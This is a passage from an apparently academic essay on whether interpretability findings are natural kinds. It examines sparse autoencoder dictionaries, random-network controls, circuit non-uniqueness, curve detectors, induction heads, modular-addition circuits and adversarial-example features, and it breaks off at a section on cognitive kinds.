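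To test whether entries were atomic, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder vectors of one dictionary, treating each vector as an activation to rebuild. This "meta" autoencoder had 2,304 entries and used about four for each vector. It broke an entry for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. To check that the parts made sense, they gave a language model descriptions of an entry's parts and asked which of five entries they came from. The model chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

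The second autoencoder is open to the same doubts as the first, since it too has a sparsity objective and a size that someone chose. It also accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation among the vectors. Some of what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists may lie in the remaining 45 per cent.

A realist can do without two of the three conditions. Water consists of hydrogen and oxygen, and chemists still treat it as a kind, so a feature that breaks down into others could also belong to a kind. Chemists also didn't need a complete list of elements to be right about gold. Uniqueness is much harder to give up, because if equally good dictionaries put the boundaries in different places, there is no reason to think that any one of them matches the kinds. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that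 suits the task.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

An untrained network is a useful control because it can't contain anything learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the same models before training, and with versions whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They also ran the trained models with a new random vector for every occurrence of a token, so that the input did not identify the token.

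For each dictionary, a language model described 100 randomly chosen entries. The researchers scored each description by how well the language model could use it to judge which tokens had activated the entry. In many settings, dictionaries for random networks scored about as well as those for trained networks. The version with meaningless tokens scored close to chance. Training made more difference in the smallest models.

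The likely reason is that a random layer still gives the same word a similar activation each time. A dictionary for a random network can therefore have an entry for "Tuesday", and the description "the word Tuesday" will predict its activity very well. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each entry's activity was spread across tokens. Entries from random networks were usually active on one token or a few, at every depth. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if entries there represented more abstract properties. The description scores largely failed to reflect this difference.

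A good description of a feature can't show that a network learned it. A dictionary entry for "Tuesday" might recur in every language model, trained or not, because of the text and the way networks process it. Not every domain has this problem. Heap and colleagues cite chess experiments in which autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

### What the data fix

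Behind these results is the question of identifiability, which asks whether the data and the assumptions together fix one decomposition, up to harmless relabelling such as the order of the entries. The four coloured shapes fail this test even if we insist on a dictionary of attributes. Take any vector $v$, add it to both colours and subtract it from both shapes. The activation for a red square is then

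$$(r+v)+(s-v)=r+s,$$

exactly as before, and the same is true of the other three objects. Nothing in the four activations fixes the direction for red. They do fix the difference between red and blue, since $(r+v)-(b+v)=r-b$ whatever $v$ is.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, gives a more extreme case, in which two features always occur together in the data. Reconstruction alone cannot separate them, so a further assumption is needed, such as sparsity. Mathematicians have proved that the sparsest dictionary can be unique if every activation is a sum of a few entries and the data contain enough different combinations. But for the coloured shapes, the sparsest dictionary contained whole objects. Even when a single best dictionary exists, training may stop at a local optimum instead.

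### Many explanations of one small network

The same problem affects circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and an output that should be 1 only when exactly one input is 1. There are several ways to compute this function, called XOR. For example, a circuit can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it can check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

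The researchers first found 85 circuits that each still gave every correct answer when the rest of the network was deleted. They then assigned logical operations to the units of each circuit in every way consistent with the activations, which produced 45,543 interpretations. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two ways of computing XOR and looking for places in the network that behaved like the intermediate steps of each. Both ways fitted, with 159 successful placements in total.

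As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Networks trained to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because less of the network was free to vary, but training on more than four functions did not reduce the number significantly further.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem. A circuit that works alone is not necessarily the one the whole network relies on, and some of the 85 may differ only by a unit that does little. Méloux and colleagues suggest that also requiring researchers to account for everything left out of a circuit might rule out some of the rivals. But they found that choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one. Language models are very different from these toy networks, but the claim that the problem disappears at scale would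 need an argument.

### How complicated a translation may be

To find the parts of a network that match an algorithm's steps, a researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies part of the activation from one run into the other. If the part holds the intermediate result she thinks it does, the output should change as the algorithm predicts. But to find the right part, she first needs a map that rewrites the activation in new coordinates, and must decide how complicated this map may be.

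Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it, if there is no limit on the map between them. The most important assumption is that each layer preserves all the information about the input. A complicated enough map can then do the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, by recovering the input, computing what the algorithm would do with it, and producing an activation that makes the network give the required answer.

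This can also happen in practice. The researchers used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a competent model should complete with "Juana". They tested whether Pythia models used an algorithm that first registers the order of the names. With a powerful non-linear map, the algorithm passed essentially every swap test even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. When they allowed only linear maps, the algorithm didn't come close to passing in a model with 410 million parameters until the model was fully trained.

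Dictionary entries are directions, so they fall under linear maps, which the theorem does not make worthless. A realist can also defend linear maps as more than a convenience, because each layer begins by multiplying its input by weights. A unit can therefore read a direction in one step, while a complicated code might take several layers to unpack. But some information does not seem to lie along separate directions. Leask and colleagues mention a group of GPT-2 dictionary entries whose combined activity on the names of weekdays forms a circle. Paulo and Belrose suggest that autoencoders with different seeds may settle on different ways of approximating such curves with straight directions. If so, the choice of entries depends partly on the method, even though the circle belongs to the network.

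### Which evidence supports which claim

Joshi and colleagues argue that many such disputes arise because researchers draw stronger conclusions than their experiments support. They use computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. Observations can show that a feature and a behaviour occur together. Interventions can show that changing the feature changes the behaviour, usually on average over many prompts. Counterfactual questions concern a particular case, for example whether a model that answered a dangerous request would have refused if one activation had been different. Answering them requires assumptions about what else would have stayed the same.

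In a pilot study, they examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. They are careful to add that this partly reflects loose vocabulary, since a word like "encodes" can mean several things. Applied to dictionary entries, their analysis looks roughly like this:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
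| The dictionary rebuilds activations accurately from few entries | It is one efficient description of the activations | Whether a different dictionary would do equally well |
| A description predicts when an entry is active on new text | The description fits the entry's activity | Whether the network uses the entry, or learned it |
| Removing an entry changes the output | The intervention has an effect on the prompts tested | Whether this is the only part that does the job |
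| Adding an entry's direction steers the model | The direction gives some control over behaviour | Whether it mixes several features, and whether the model uses it in normal operation |
| A theorem shows that the method recovers the underlying factors | The entries match those factors, up to order and scale, if the assumptions hold | Whether the assumptions hold for this model and these data |

Someone who only wants a tool may not care about the last column. Joshi and colleagues report that supporters of a pragmatic approach would judge methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that such success matters only if it carries over to other tasks, and point out that detectors built from dictionary entries have failed when the data changed. Predicting when a tool will stop working requires knowing which features it depends on.

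### Methods with stronger assumptions

Some newer methods try to supply what the standard objective lacks. Sparse shift autoencoders, which Joshi and colleagues discuss, learn from pairs of texts that differ in a few respects. In the coloured-shapes example, changing either a red square or a red circle to blue shifts the activation by $b-r$. A dictionary of differences can therefore represent both changes with one entry, whereas the object dictionary would need four. Under suitable assumptions, the method provably recovers the factors that vary, up to order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always changed together in the pairs, the method could not separate them.

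Other changes address particular faults. A Matryoshka autoencoder nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and trains each to reconstruct the activations by itself. The general entries in the smallest dictionary must therefore stay active even when a more specific entry exists, which discourages absorption. Archetypal autoencoders, which Fel and colleagues introduced for vision models in 2025, build entries from averages of real activations to make repeated runs agree more. Joshi and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment in which a penalty that pushed features towards right angles to one another reduced interference between them when researchers intervened.

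Greater stability is evidence about the network only if the method doesn't guarantee it. Researchers could get perfect agreement by always using the same seed, as the Gemma Scope collection shows in part. A restriction on the entries might likewise produce the same poor dictionary every time. To show that a restriction helped, researchers would need a result that the restriction doesn't guarantee, such as better predictions about what happens when they remove an entry.

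### Several correct decompositions

Williams and colleagues, who compared the parts of a network to cells and organs, would say that there need not be one correct dictionary. A small dictionary might be best for explaining why a network confuses colours, and a large one for finding out whether it recognises a particular object. Similarly, Joshi and colleagues say that finding the right subspace may be enough to steer a model, while editing a single item of knowledge requires the individual features within that subspace.

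This pluralist reply works better for dictionaries of different sizes than for dictionaries trained from different seeds. Researchers don't choose seeds to suit different questions, so a difference of purpose can't explain why the dictionaries disagree. Méloux and colleagues also fixed the purpose and the standard of success before counting explanations, and still found thousands. They compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different basic quantities but give the same predictions. But physicists can translate one formulation into the other. If researchers could rewrite each entry of one dictionary as a short combination of entries from another, the disagreement would be just as harmless. The seed experiments matched only single entries, so they don't show how often such a translation is possible.

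A realist who accepts pluralism must give up the idea of a single catalogue of features. The number of features in a model would be defined only relative to a dictionary. An engineer who checked every entry in one dictionary for signs of danger could not conclude that the model contained no other dangerous features. The realist would also need to say what makes a decomposition correct besides its usefulness, since otherwise the position is hard to distinguish from conventionalism.

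One answer is to treat whatever all the good decompositions preserve as real. For the coloured shapes, this would include the difference between red and blue, and for the weekdays it might be the circle. These facts about the network don't depend on the choice of dictionary, and they could still support predictions about other networks. But then any natural kinds would be kinds of differences, subspaces and shapes. A published list of dictionary entries would be evidence about them, as a list of symptoms is evidence about diseases.

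### Checks on a dictionary feature

No single test can show that an entry reflects the network, but each of the following would rule out a way in which the method might have produced it:

- Train several dictionaries with different seeds, and use at least one method that doesn't rely on sparsity. If only sparse autoencoders find the feature, their shared objective may be responsible.
- Repeat the whole procedure on a network with random weights. An entry that appears there as well may be real, but training did not put it there.
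- Change the size of the dictionary and look for holes. An entry for L-words that ignores "lion" in one dictionary but not in another has a boundary that the autoencoder drew.
- Test near misses. If the description is "French text", try Spanish text and English text about France, because the examples that suggested a description can't also confirm it.
- Remove the feature, then add it at a strength that occurs naturally, and measure what else changes. A direction that works only at ten times its usual strength may push the network into states it never normally reaches.
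- Use the feature to predict the response to a new combination, such as the blue triangle. This is the most direct way to tell an attribute from a memorised object.
- Trace the weights that produce the feature and those that read it, as Olah and colleagues did for curve detectors.

A feature that fails the test with different seeds could still be real, since a dictionary of limited size may leave it out. But if the feature also has no distinctive effect when researchers intervene on it, and does not help with new combinations, there is little reason to attribute it to the network.

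## Four candidate kinds tested against the criteria

The rival accounts of natural kinds suggest four questions about any class of features: whether its properties cluster, whether a known cause holds them together, whether findings about the class extend to new networks, and whether people with other aims would pick out the same class. Researchers have studied curve detectors, induction heads, circuits for modular arithmetic, and the features behind adversarial examples closely enough to attempt answers, though the evidence is much better for some than others.

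### Curve detectors

The best-studied curve detectors are ten neurons in mixed3b, a layer of InceptionV1. Each one connects to every simpler curve detector in the previous layer through a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each nearby position in the image. Olah and colleagues found that when both neurons prefer the same orientation, the large positive weights in the grid trace an arc. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence that short pieces of curve lie end to end along that arc. The weights from earlier detectors for the opposite orientation are negative there, so a curve that bends the wrong way lowers the total. The ReLU then sets the total to zero unless it is positive.

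In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) checked whether one of these neurons behaves as this account predicts. It was active in only 11 per cent of cases. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. His labels separated strong activations from weak ones well, but weak activations were harder to interpret. When the researchers weighted images by how much they contributed to the neuron's average output, clear and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent. They attributed much of the remainder to faint curves that Cammarata had missed, which they found by tracing the neuron's activity back to the previous layer. They may be right, but they used their own understanding of the neuron to correct the labels that were supposed to test it. Results were cleaner with drawings, where simple curves of the right orientation raised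 the activation by up to 24 standard deviations and changes of colour or brightness made little difference.

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben doubts that evidence of this sort is enough. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), he holds that part of a model represents a concept only if it is active on instances of the concept and removing or altering it changes what the model can do with the concept. He finds the usual evidence for single units weak on both counts. One well-known method accepted a match if the region where a unit was active and the region people had labelled shared as little as 4 per cent of their combined area. In one network, the method matched up to 37 units to "airplane". Removing matched units lowered accuracy on the relevant class by about 8 per cent on average.

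The case for curve detectors is stronger, because researchers have also traced their weights and rebuilt them by hand. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) report that the hand-built neurons roughly match the learned ones across a range of sizes and orientations. The proposed procedure is therefore sufficient to detect curves, but the match doesn't show how much InceptionV1 relies on its curve detectors to classify images, which is closer to what Freiesleben asks.

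Curve detectors also share a property that nobody used to pick them out, which matters more for a natural kind. They respond slightly more when short lines stick out at right angles from the curve, like the teeth of a comb. Cammarata and colleagues report this "combing" in many models, including some trained on photographs of places, and mention weak evidence of it in a macaque's visual cortex. They don't know why it occurs. Combing might help to recognise common objects, such as wheels with spokes and clock faces with marks around the rim, or it might be a side effect of an easy way to build curve detectors out of line detectors. A side effect would be better evidence of a shared mechanism, because the task would not require it.

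Researchers have also tried once to predict curve detectors in a new kind of network. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that the weights behind InceptionV1's curve detectors are roughly rotated copies of one pattern. The researchers then trained a network in which half the neurons had to come in sets of 16 rotated copies. Its accuracy was very poor, but it still contained curve detectors, along with counterparts of InceptionV1's boundary and fur detectors. The design guaranteed rotated copies but did not require the repeated pattern to be a curve. However, the researchers judged the match by eye and trained both networks on ImageNet.

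It is less clear what the members of the kind are. The ten neurons leave gaps between the orientations they cover. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer and found entries that matched the known neurons and others that filled several of the gaps. One neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations split mainly into three entries, one for each orientation and a third for both. The third weakened as Gorton increased the sparsity penalty, so it may have been a product of the autoencoder.

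Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that neurons and dictionary entries are both fragments of something continuous. Their method selects a few blocks of directions instead of a few single directions, and lets the activation vary freely within each selected block. One 16-dimensional block covered curves of every orientation. As a curve turns through 360 degrees, the block's contribution to the activation traces a closed loop. Waves that repeat once, twice and three times per turn accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the loop's variance. The researchers call the many separate curve entries an artefact of the sparse autoencoder.

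The method assumes that features are low-dimensional regions, so it was likely to find some. However, the block's variance could have been spread over all 16 dimensions, and most of it lay in the six needed for three waves. The argument is persuasive about dictionary entries, because their number depends on the size of the dictionary. It is weaker against neurons, because each neuron has its own ReLU and later layers apply separate weights to its output. The best candidate for a kind is probably the whole family of curve detectors, since the number of members and their spacing can vary between networks while the overall pattern stays the same.

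It isn't always clear which neurons belong to the family. One neuron in the next layer detects the rims of cups and pans seen from the side, though it at first seems to detect upward-facing curves and also responds at two other angles. Cammarata and colleagues call it a tilted-circle detector but admit that this is a judgement call. Boyd's account predicts such intermediate cases.

People with other aims would probably want the class too. Neuroscientists have looked for curve-detecting cells in animals, and engineers need to find curves in aerial photographs and medical scans. Cammarata and colleagues built a rough curve-tracing tool from InceptionV1's neurons.

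### Induction heads

Transformers contain attention heads, components that copy information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key at every earlier position. It then copies the most information from the positions whose keys match best.

An induction head uses this process to continue a repeated sequence. Suppose a model reads "Mira Tolk laughed. Mira" and has to predict the next word. If each word is one token, it can do so as follows:

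1. In an early layer, another head, called a previous-token head, adds to each position a record of the token before it. The position of "Tolk" now contains the information that "Mira" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "Mira" matches keys that record "Mira" as the previous token. The best match is the position of "Tolk".
3. The head copies "Tolk" from that position, which raises the model's estimate of the probability that "Tolk" comes next.

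The procedure doesn't depend on knowing anything about Mira Tolk, so researchers can test for it with meaningless text. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and colleagues (2022) gave models a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence and made the model more likely to predict that token next.

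Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads produce most of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to make better predictions without any change to its weights. They measured this ability by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In 34 transformers of various sizes, the score jumped early in training, at about the time induction heads formed. One-layer models showed no such jump, as expected if the mechanism needs two heads in succession. When they changed the design so that a single layer could combine information about neighbouring tokens, one-layer models formed induction heads and showed the jump too.

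Changing a model's design gives good evidence about what induction heads need, because it tests a proposed cause directly. Removing induction heads from small models also showed that in-context learning depended on them. For the largest models, with up to 13 billion parameters, most of the evidence was that induction heads appeared when in-context learning improved, and something else that appeared at the same stage of training could have caused the improvement.

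Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, dispute the larger claim. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a summary of the task a prompt demonstrates. Given the prompt "hot, cold; tall, short; fast", for example, such a head might carry something like "give the opposite". Across 12 language models, performance on tasks taught by a few examples depended mainly on function vector heads, especially in the larger models. Many of these heads began as induction heads and changed during training.

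The two papers conflict less than they may seem to, because they measured different things. A model can predict the 500th token of a novel better than the 50th because a character's name has already appeared, which requires no understanding of a task. Induction heads could account for much of this improvement even if they contribute little to finding opposites. But Olsson and colleagues' broad claim about in-context learning needs narrowing.

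This matters less for whether induction heads are a natural kind. Gallium is a natural kind, although it explains very little of chemistry. A better objection is that the class may contain more than one kind. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht et al., 2025) distinguishes heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy whole words by meaning. Models rely on the token heads to copy nonsense and on the word heads to translate single words. When the researchers disabled the token heads, models began to paraphrase text they would otherwise have copied exactly. "Induction" might therefore be a useful name for two different mechanisms, as "jade" is for two different minerals. It might also name a genus that includes both sorts of head, since both retrieve what followed an earlier match.

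The properties that define an induction head can't count as evidence that its properties cluster. But induction heads also depend on previous-token heads in earlier layers and tend to appear at a similar point in training, and removing them has a predictable effect. Anyone who finds an induction head in an unfamiliar transformer therefore has good reason to look for a previous-token head in an earlier layer. This inference doesn't extend to networks without attention, which may learn to continue repeated sequences in other ways.

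People with different aims might draw the boundary around induction heads in different places. Someone worried that a chatbot will repeat a customer's phone number would care about exact copying, while a linguist might group the heads that copy meaning with other parts that handle translation. An engineer trying to save memory would want to know which heads use distant text, a class that would include many induction heads but also other heads.

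### Circuits for modular addition and group operations

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Seven hours after eight o'clock is three o'clock, because 15 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 12. Researchers replace 12 with some number $n$, often a prime such as 59 or 113, train small networks on part of the addition table, and test them on the remaining sums. The task has no practical use, but it is simple enough that researchers can work out the procedure a network has learned.

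Networks usually place each number on one or more circles. On a circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ has the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/n$, so counting from 0 to $n$ goes round $k$ times. A network can then add numbers by adding angles, with the help of the identity

$$\cos(wa+wb)=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

It gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct remainder. If $k$ and $n$ have a common factor, other answers tie with it. Even without a tie, some wrong answers may score nearly as well, so networks add up the scores from several frequencies.

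Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this procedure the clock and described another, the pizza. A pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint's angle is halfway between the two angles, so doubling it gives their sum. For eight and seven on a 12-hour circle, the angles are 240 and 210 degrees. The midpoint is at 225 degrees, and doubling this gives 450, which is the same as 90 degrees, or three o'clock.

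The trouble is that the midpoint of two opposite points is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. One and seven o'clock are opposite, so on this circle the pizza method gives no answer at all. More generally, its score for an answer $c$ is

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The first factor shrinks as the points approach opposite sides. When $n$ is prime, no two points are exactly opposite, and two numbers that are nearly opposite at one frequency may not be at another. A pizza network with several circles can therefore still be accurate, but its confidence, unlike a clock network's, depends on the difference between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's design or starting weights could determine which procedure it learned, and that some networks ran several procedures in parallel.

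Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, asked how far such solutions recur in a wider class of tasks. A group, in the mathematical sense, is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five cards. A representation of a group assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each operation $a$ so that multiplying matrices matches combining operations, $\rho(a)\rho(b)=\rho(ab)$. The researchers proposed that networks score a possible answer $c$ by

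$$\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right),$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the entries on the matrix's diagonal. When $c=ab$, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In modular addition the matrices can be rotations of a circle, and the formula reduces to twice the clock score.

Group theory fixes the list of basic representations a network can use. Chughtai and colleagues found that their networks used representations from this list, but networks with different seeds learned different ones and in different orders. They therefore called their evidence for universality mixed. The family of solutions recurred, but a researcher couldn't predict from the members one network used which ones the next would use.

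Even the family is open to dispute. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Dashiell Stander and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained on the groups of rearrangements of five and six objects, and concluded that the networks relied on the groups' subgroups instead. The cosets in the title are shifted copies of a subgroup. On a clock face, the hours 0, 3, 6 and 9 form a subgroup, and 1, 4, 7 and 10 are one of its cosets.

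*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) uses cosets to give a single description of the clock and the pizza. It starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one split a problem about remainders into smaller ones. To add 8 and 7 on a 12-hour clock, one can first take their remainders on division by 3. These are 2 and 1, which add up to 3, so the answer is divisible by 3 and must be 0, 3, 6 or 9. The remainders on division by 4 are 0 and 3, which add up to 3, so the answer must also be 3, 7 or 11, which leaves only 3.

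A prime number can't be split into factors this way, so the paper introduces approximate cosets, which are sets of roughly evenly spaced numbers to which a neuron responds positively. Intersecting enough of them still leaves one answer, and the number of smaller problems grows only with the logarithm of $n$. The paper reports that this description fits all the architectures it tested, and it compares the clock and the pizza to different machine code for the same program.

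Not every successful network would fit this description, since one that had memorised the whole addition table would give correct answers without needing cosets. But the description becomes easier to satisfy the more loosely one defines an approximate coset.

Findings about some of these solutions extend further than findings about others. The frequencies a network uses depend on its seed, so "networks with frequency 14" is a poor candidate for a kind. Classifying a network as a "pizza network" lets us reliably predict which sums it will answer with the least confidence, but only networks of that type follow this pattern. The abstract algorithm applies to both types but doesn't predict the pattern. In the terms Paul Griffiths used to grade categories, the abstract class has more scope and the narrower ones have more force, but both could be kinds, as metal and gold are.

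Their cause is unusually well understood, because the arithmetic limits which compact solutions can work. It is less certain whether people with other aims would need these classes, since few people care about toy networks. Guaranteeing a network's accuracy would require distinguishing the clock from the pizza, but finding out whether it had memorised the table would not. There are signs that networks other than toys also use circles. Fel and colleagues cite several studies that found similar periodic structure in language models doing modular addition, and they found related waves in InceptionV1's curve detectors.

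### Predictive features that people cannot recognise

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a network misclassify it. In a famous case, researchers changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that people saw no difference, and a classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. The same altered images often fooled other networks too, and even led them to the same wrong labels. This was evidence against what many researchers had assumed at first, that such mistakes came from quirks of particular networks.

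Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues explained this by proposing that the alterations carry real information, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They used "feature" to mean any function $f$ of the input $x$, whether or not a network has a part that computes it. The label $y$ is 1 for one category and −1 for the other, and a feature is useful if the average of $y f(x)$ is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the small change to each input that lowers $y f(x)$ the most.

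A feature can be useful without being robust. Suppose that each of 1,000 independent measurements of a photograph averages 0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1. A single measurement barely helps to tell dogs from cats. The sum of all 1,000 averages 100 for dogs, with a standard deviation of about 32, so it correctly identifies more than 99 per cent of them. But if an attacker can lower every measurement by 0.3, the average sum for dogs falls to −200, and a network that relies on the sum will label nearly all of them cats.

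To test the proposal, Ilyas and colleagues altered ordinary photographs slightly until a trained network assigned each one to a new category chosen at random. They then labelled each photograph with its new category, so a picture that looked to people like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a second network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs in ten categories. It classified about 63 per cent correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The tiny alterations must therefore have carried information about what real cats look like. They also found that removing features like these alterations from the training data made networks less likely to misclassify altered pictures, but less accurate on ordinary ones.

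Not every adversarial example works this way. In a published discussion of the paper, Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that contained no generally useful information. People may also be able to perceive these features to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner 2020) describes experiments in which people did well above chance at guessing how a computer would label adversarial images, many of which looked like nonsense.

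The philosopher Cameron Buckner connects the discovery with Goodman's puzzle about green and grue. Quine suggested that people find some categories natural because evolution shaped their senses to track properties that helped their ancestors survive. A network has a different history and may detect other properties that predict just as well. If so, our sense of which categories are natural might exclude some that a science could use.

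But useful features aren't always real properties of the things they help to predict. Buckner argues that researchers have treated features as either signal or noise and neglected a third possibility, that they are artefacts. You can use a lens flare in a photograph to work out where the light was coming from, but the scene contained no row of glowing discs, because the flare was produced by light interacting with the lens. Something similar happens when mathematicians approximate a sudden step by adding up smooth waves. However many waves they add, the sum overshoots next to the step, which helps to locate the step but makes it look higher than it is.

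Whether to call something an artefact also depends on what one wants to know. J. J. Abrams filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares on purpose, and Buckner doesn't count those as artefacts. We can't dismiss a feature just because people don't perceive it, either. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see patterns in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us.

Buckner suggests three ways to investigate. Researchers could find out which design choices produce which features, as engineers did when they traced checkerboard patterns in generated images to one operation in the network. They could check whether very different methods find the same feature. They could also test whether changing the feature changes anything else, since a feature can be a reliable sign of something without affecting it. For example, Buckner used to get a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads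 across the field of vision, whenever he cycled through a certain German forest on a sunny day. The aura was a perfect sign that he was in the forest, but treating it would not have changed the forest.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Ang Li, Yifei Wang and colleagues (2023) later tested whether features that work well for networks trained on labelled images are also useful in networks trained by other methods, including some that learn by filling in hidden parts of a picture. The robust features transferred well, but the features that people can't recognise were of little use. This suggests that many of the unrecognisable features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They still predict labels for new photographs, so they aren't noise.

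Freiesleben is more optimistic about such features. He speculates that the useful concepts people don't use outnumber the ones they do. For example, a typical sweater texture may distinguish sweaters from shoes, although people go by shape because it is easier to see from a distance. He also warns that a feature that predicts an outcome may not cause it. Attackers have made a credit model approve a loan by adding a pet bird to the applicant's data, but buying a bird does not make anyone more likely to repay a loan.

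Features that people can't recognise are a poor candidate for a natural kind when treated as a single class. The class is defined by the limits of human recognition, much as "colours that people can't see" groups infrared with ultraviolet. If we learn that one feature in the class represents a fabric texture, we can infer nothing about the next. Fragility doesn't unite the class or separate it from familiar features. Cammarata and colleagues found that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation of a curve detector, which is a familiar feature, by several standard deviations.

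A particular feature in the class could still belong to a kind. To show that it does, researchers would need to identify the part of the network that responds to it, find the same part in networks trained by different methods, and show that these parts share other properties. Ilyas and colleagues inferred from networks' behavior that such features exist, but did not locate the parts that respond to them.

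### Where the accounts disagree

Accounts of natural kinds can differ on whether the hand-built curve neurons are curve detectors. Khalidi could count them, because they have the same core as the trained ones and that core produces the same responses. An essentialist who took the procedure to be the essence would agree, just as a synthetic diamond is a diamond. On Boyd's account, they belong if the pattern of weights is the mechanism that defines the kind, but not if training on photographs is, because a researcher chose their weights. This is an instance of Craver's objection that people have to decide which mechanism matters.

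On Slater's account, induction heads can be a kind even if some later become function vector heads, provided that heads which pass the test usually have the other properties while they pass it. Magnus would judge the class by what it helps to explain in a particular domain. It is hard to explain the copying of repeated text without induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt's results suggest that function vector heads better explain how models learn a task from a few examples. Magnus can therefore accept induction heads as a kind for the first domain but not the second.

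Accounts of natural kinds that emphasise causes treat the clock and pizza procedures differently from accounts that emphasise prediction. For Khalidi, the two procedures have different causal cores, though they may share a more abstract one. Slater would consider only which properties stay together under the changes that matter to a researcher. The abstract class that covers both procedures is more stable when the architecture varies, but the narrower classes may give better predictions if it stays fixed. An essentialist has a better case here than with curve detectors, because we can state mathematically exactly what a clock circuit computes. However, trained networks only approximate that computation, and some combine more than one procedure.

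The sharpest disagreement is over a feature that only a being with very different senses could use. A realist can say that the feature belongs to a natural kind even if no one ever needs the category. On Franklin-Hall's theory, it would not belong to one if it were useless to actual inquirers and to others fairly similar to them. Slater could accept the feature once its properties proved stable, but Boyd and Khalidi would want to know more about what causes those properties.

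The table gives a verdict on each class as the evidence stands.

| Candidate | Do its properties cluster? | Does a known cause hold them together? | Do findings extend to new networks? | Would people with other aims pick out the same class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve detectors | Yes, including combing, which nobody used to define them | Partly: the weights explain the responses, but why training produces combing is unknown | Yes among several image classifiers, though researchers mostly judged the matches by eye | Probably, though they may disagree about whether the unit is a neuron or the whole family |
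| Induction heads | Yes, though copying by token and by meaning may need separate classes | Yes: they depend on previous-token heads, and changing the architecture changes when they form | Yes among transformers; not to networks without attention | Partly: those interested in exact copying would, but others might draw wider or narrower boundaries |
| Modular addition and group circuits | Yes for the clock and the pizza; more loosely for the abstract algorithm | Yes: the mathematics limits which compact solutions work | The general strategy does, but the choice of frequencies or representations does not | Uncertain, because the task is artificial and different aims favour different levels |
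| Predictive features people can't recognise | No for the class as a whole; unknown for most individual features | No single cause; some seem to depend on the training method | Often among networks trained on labelled images, but poorly to other training methods | No, because the class depends on what people can recognise |

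## Whether cognitive kinds extend to neural networks

Researchers found curve detectors and induction heads by looking inside networks. They also borrow words for describing minds, as when they label a feature "deception" or say that a model has concepts, beliefs and memories. These words may refer to cognitive kinds, which are natural kinds of mental state, process or capacity. If they do, psychologists' findings about people might help predict what a network will do. But this works only if the category is a natural kind in people and something in the network belongs to it.

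### Khalidi's case for cognitive kinds

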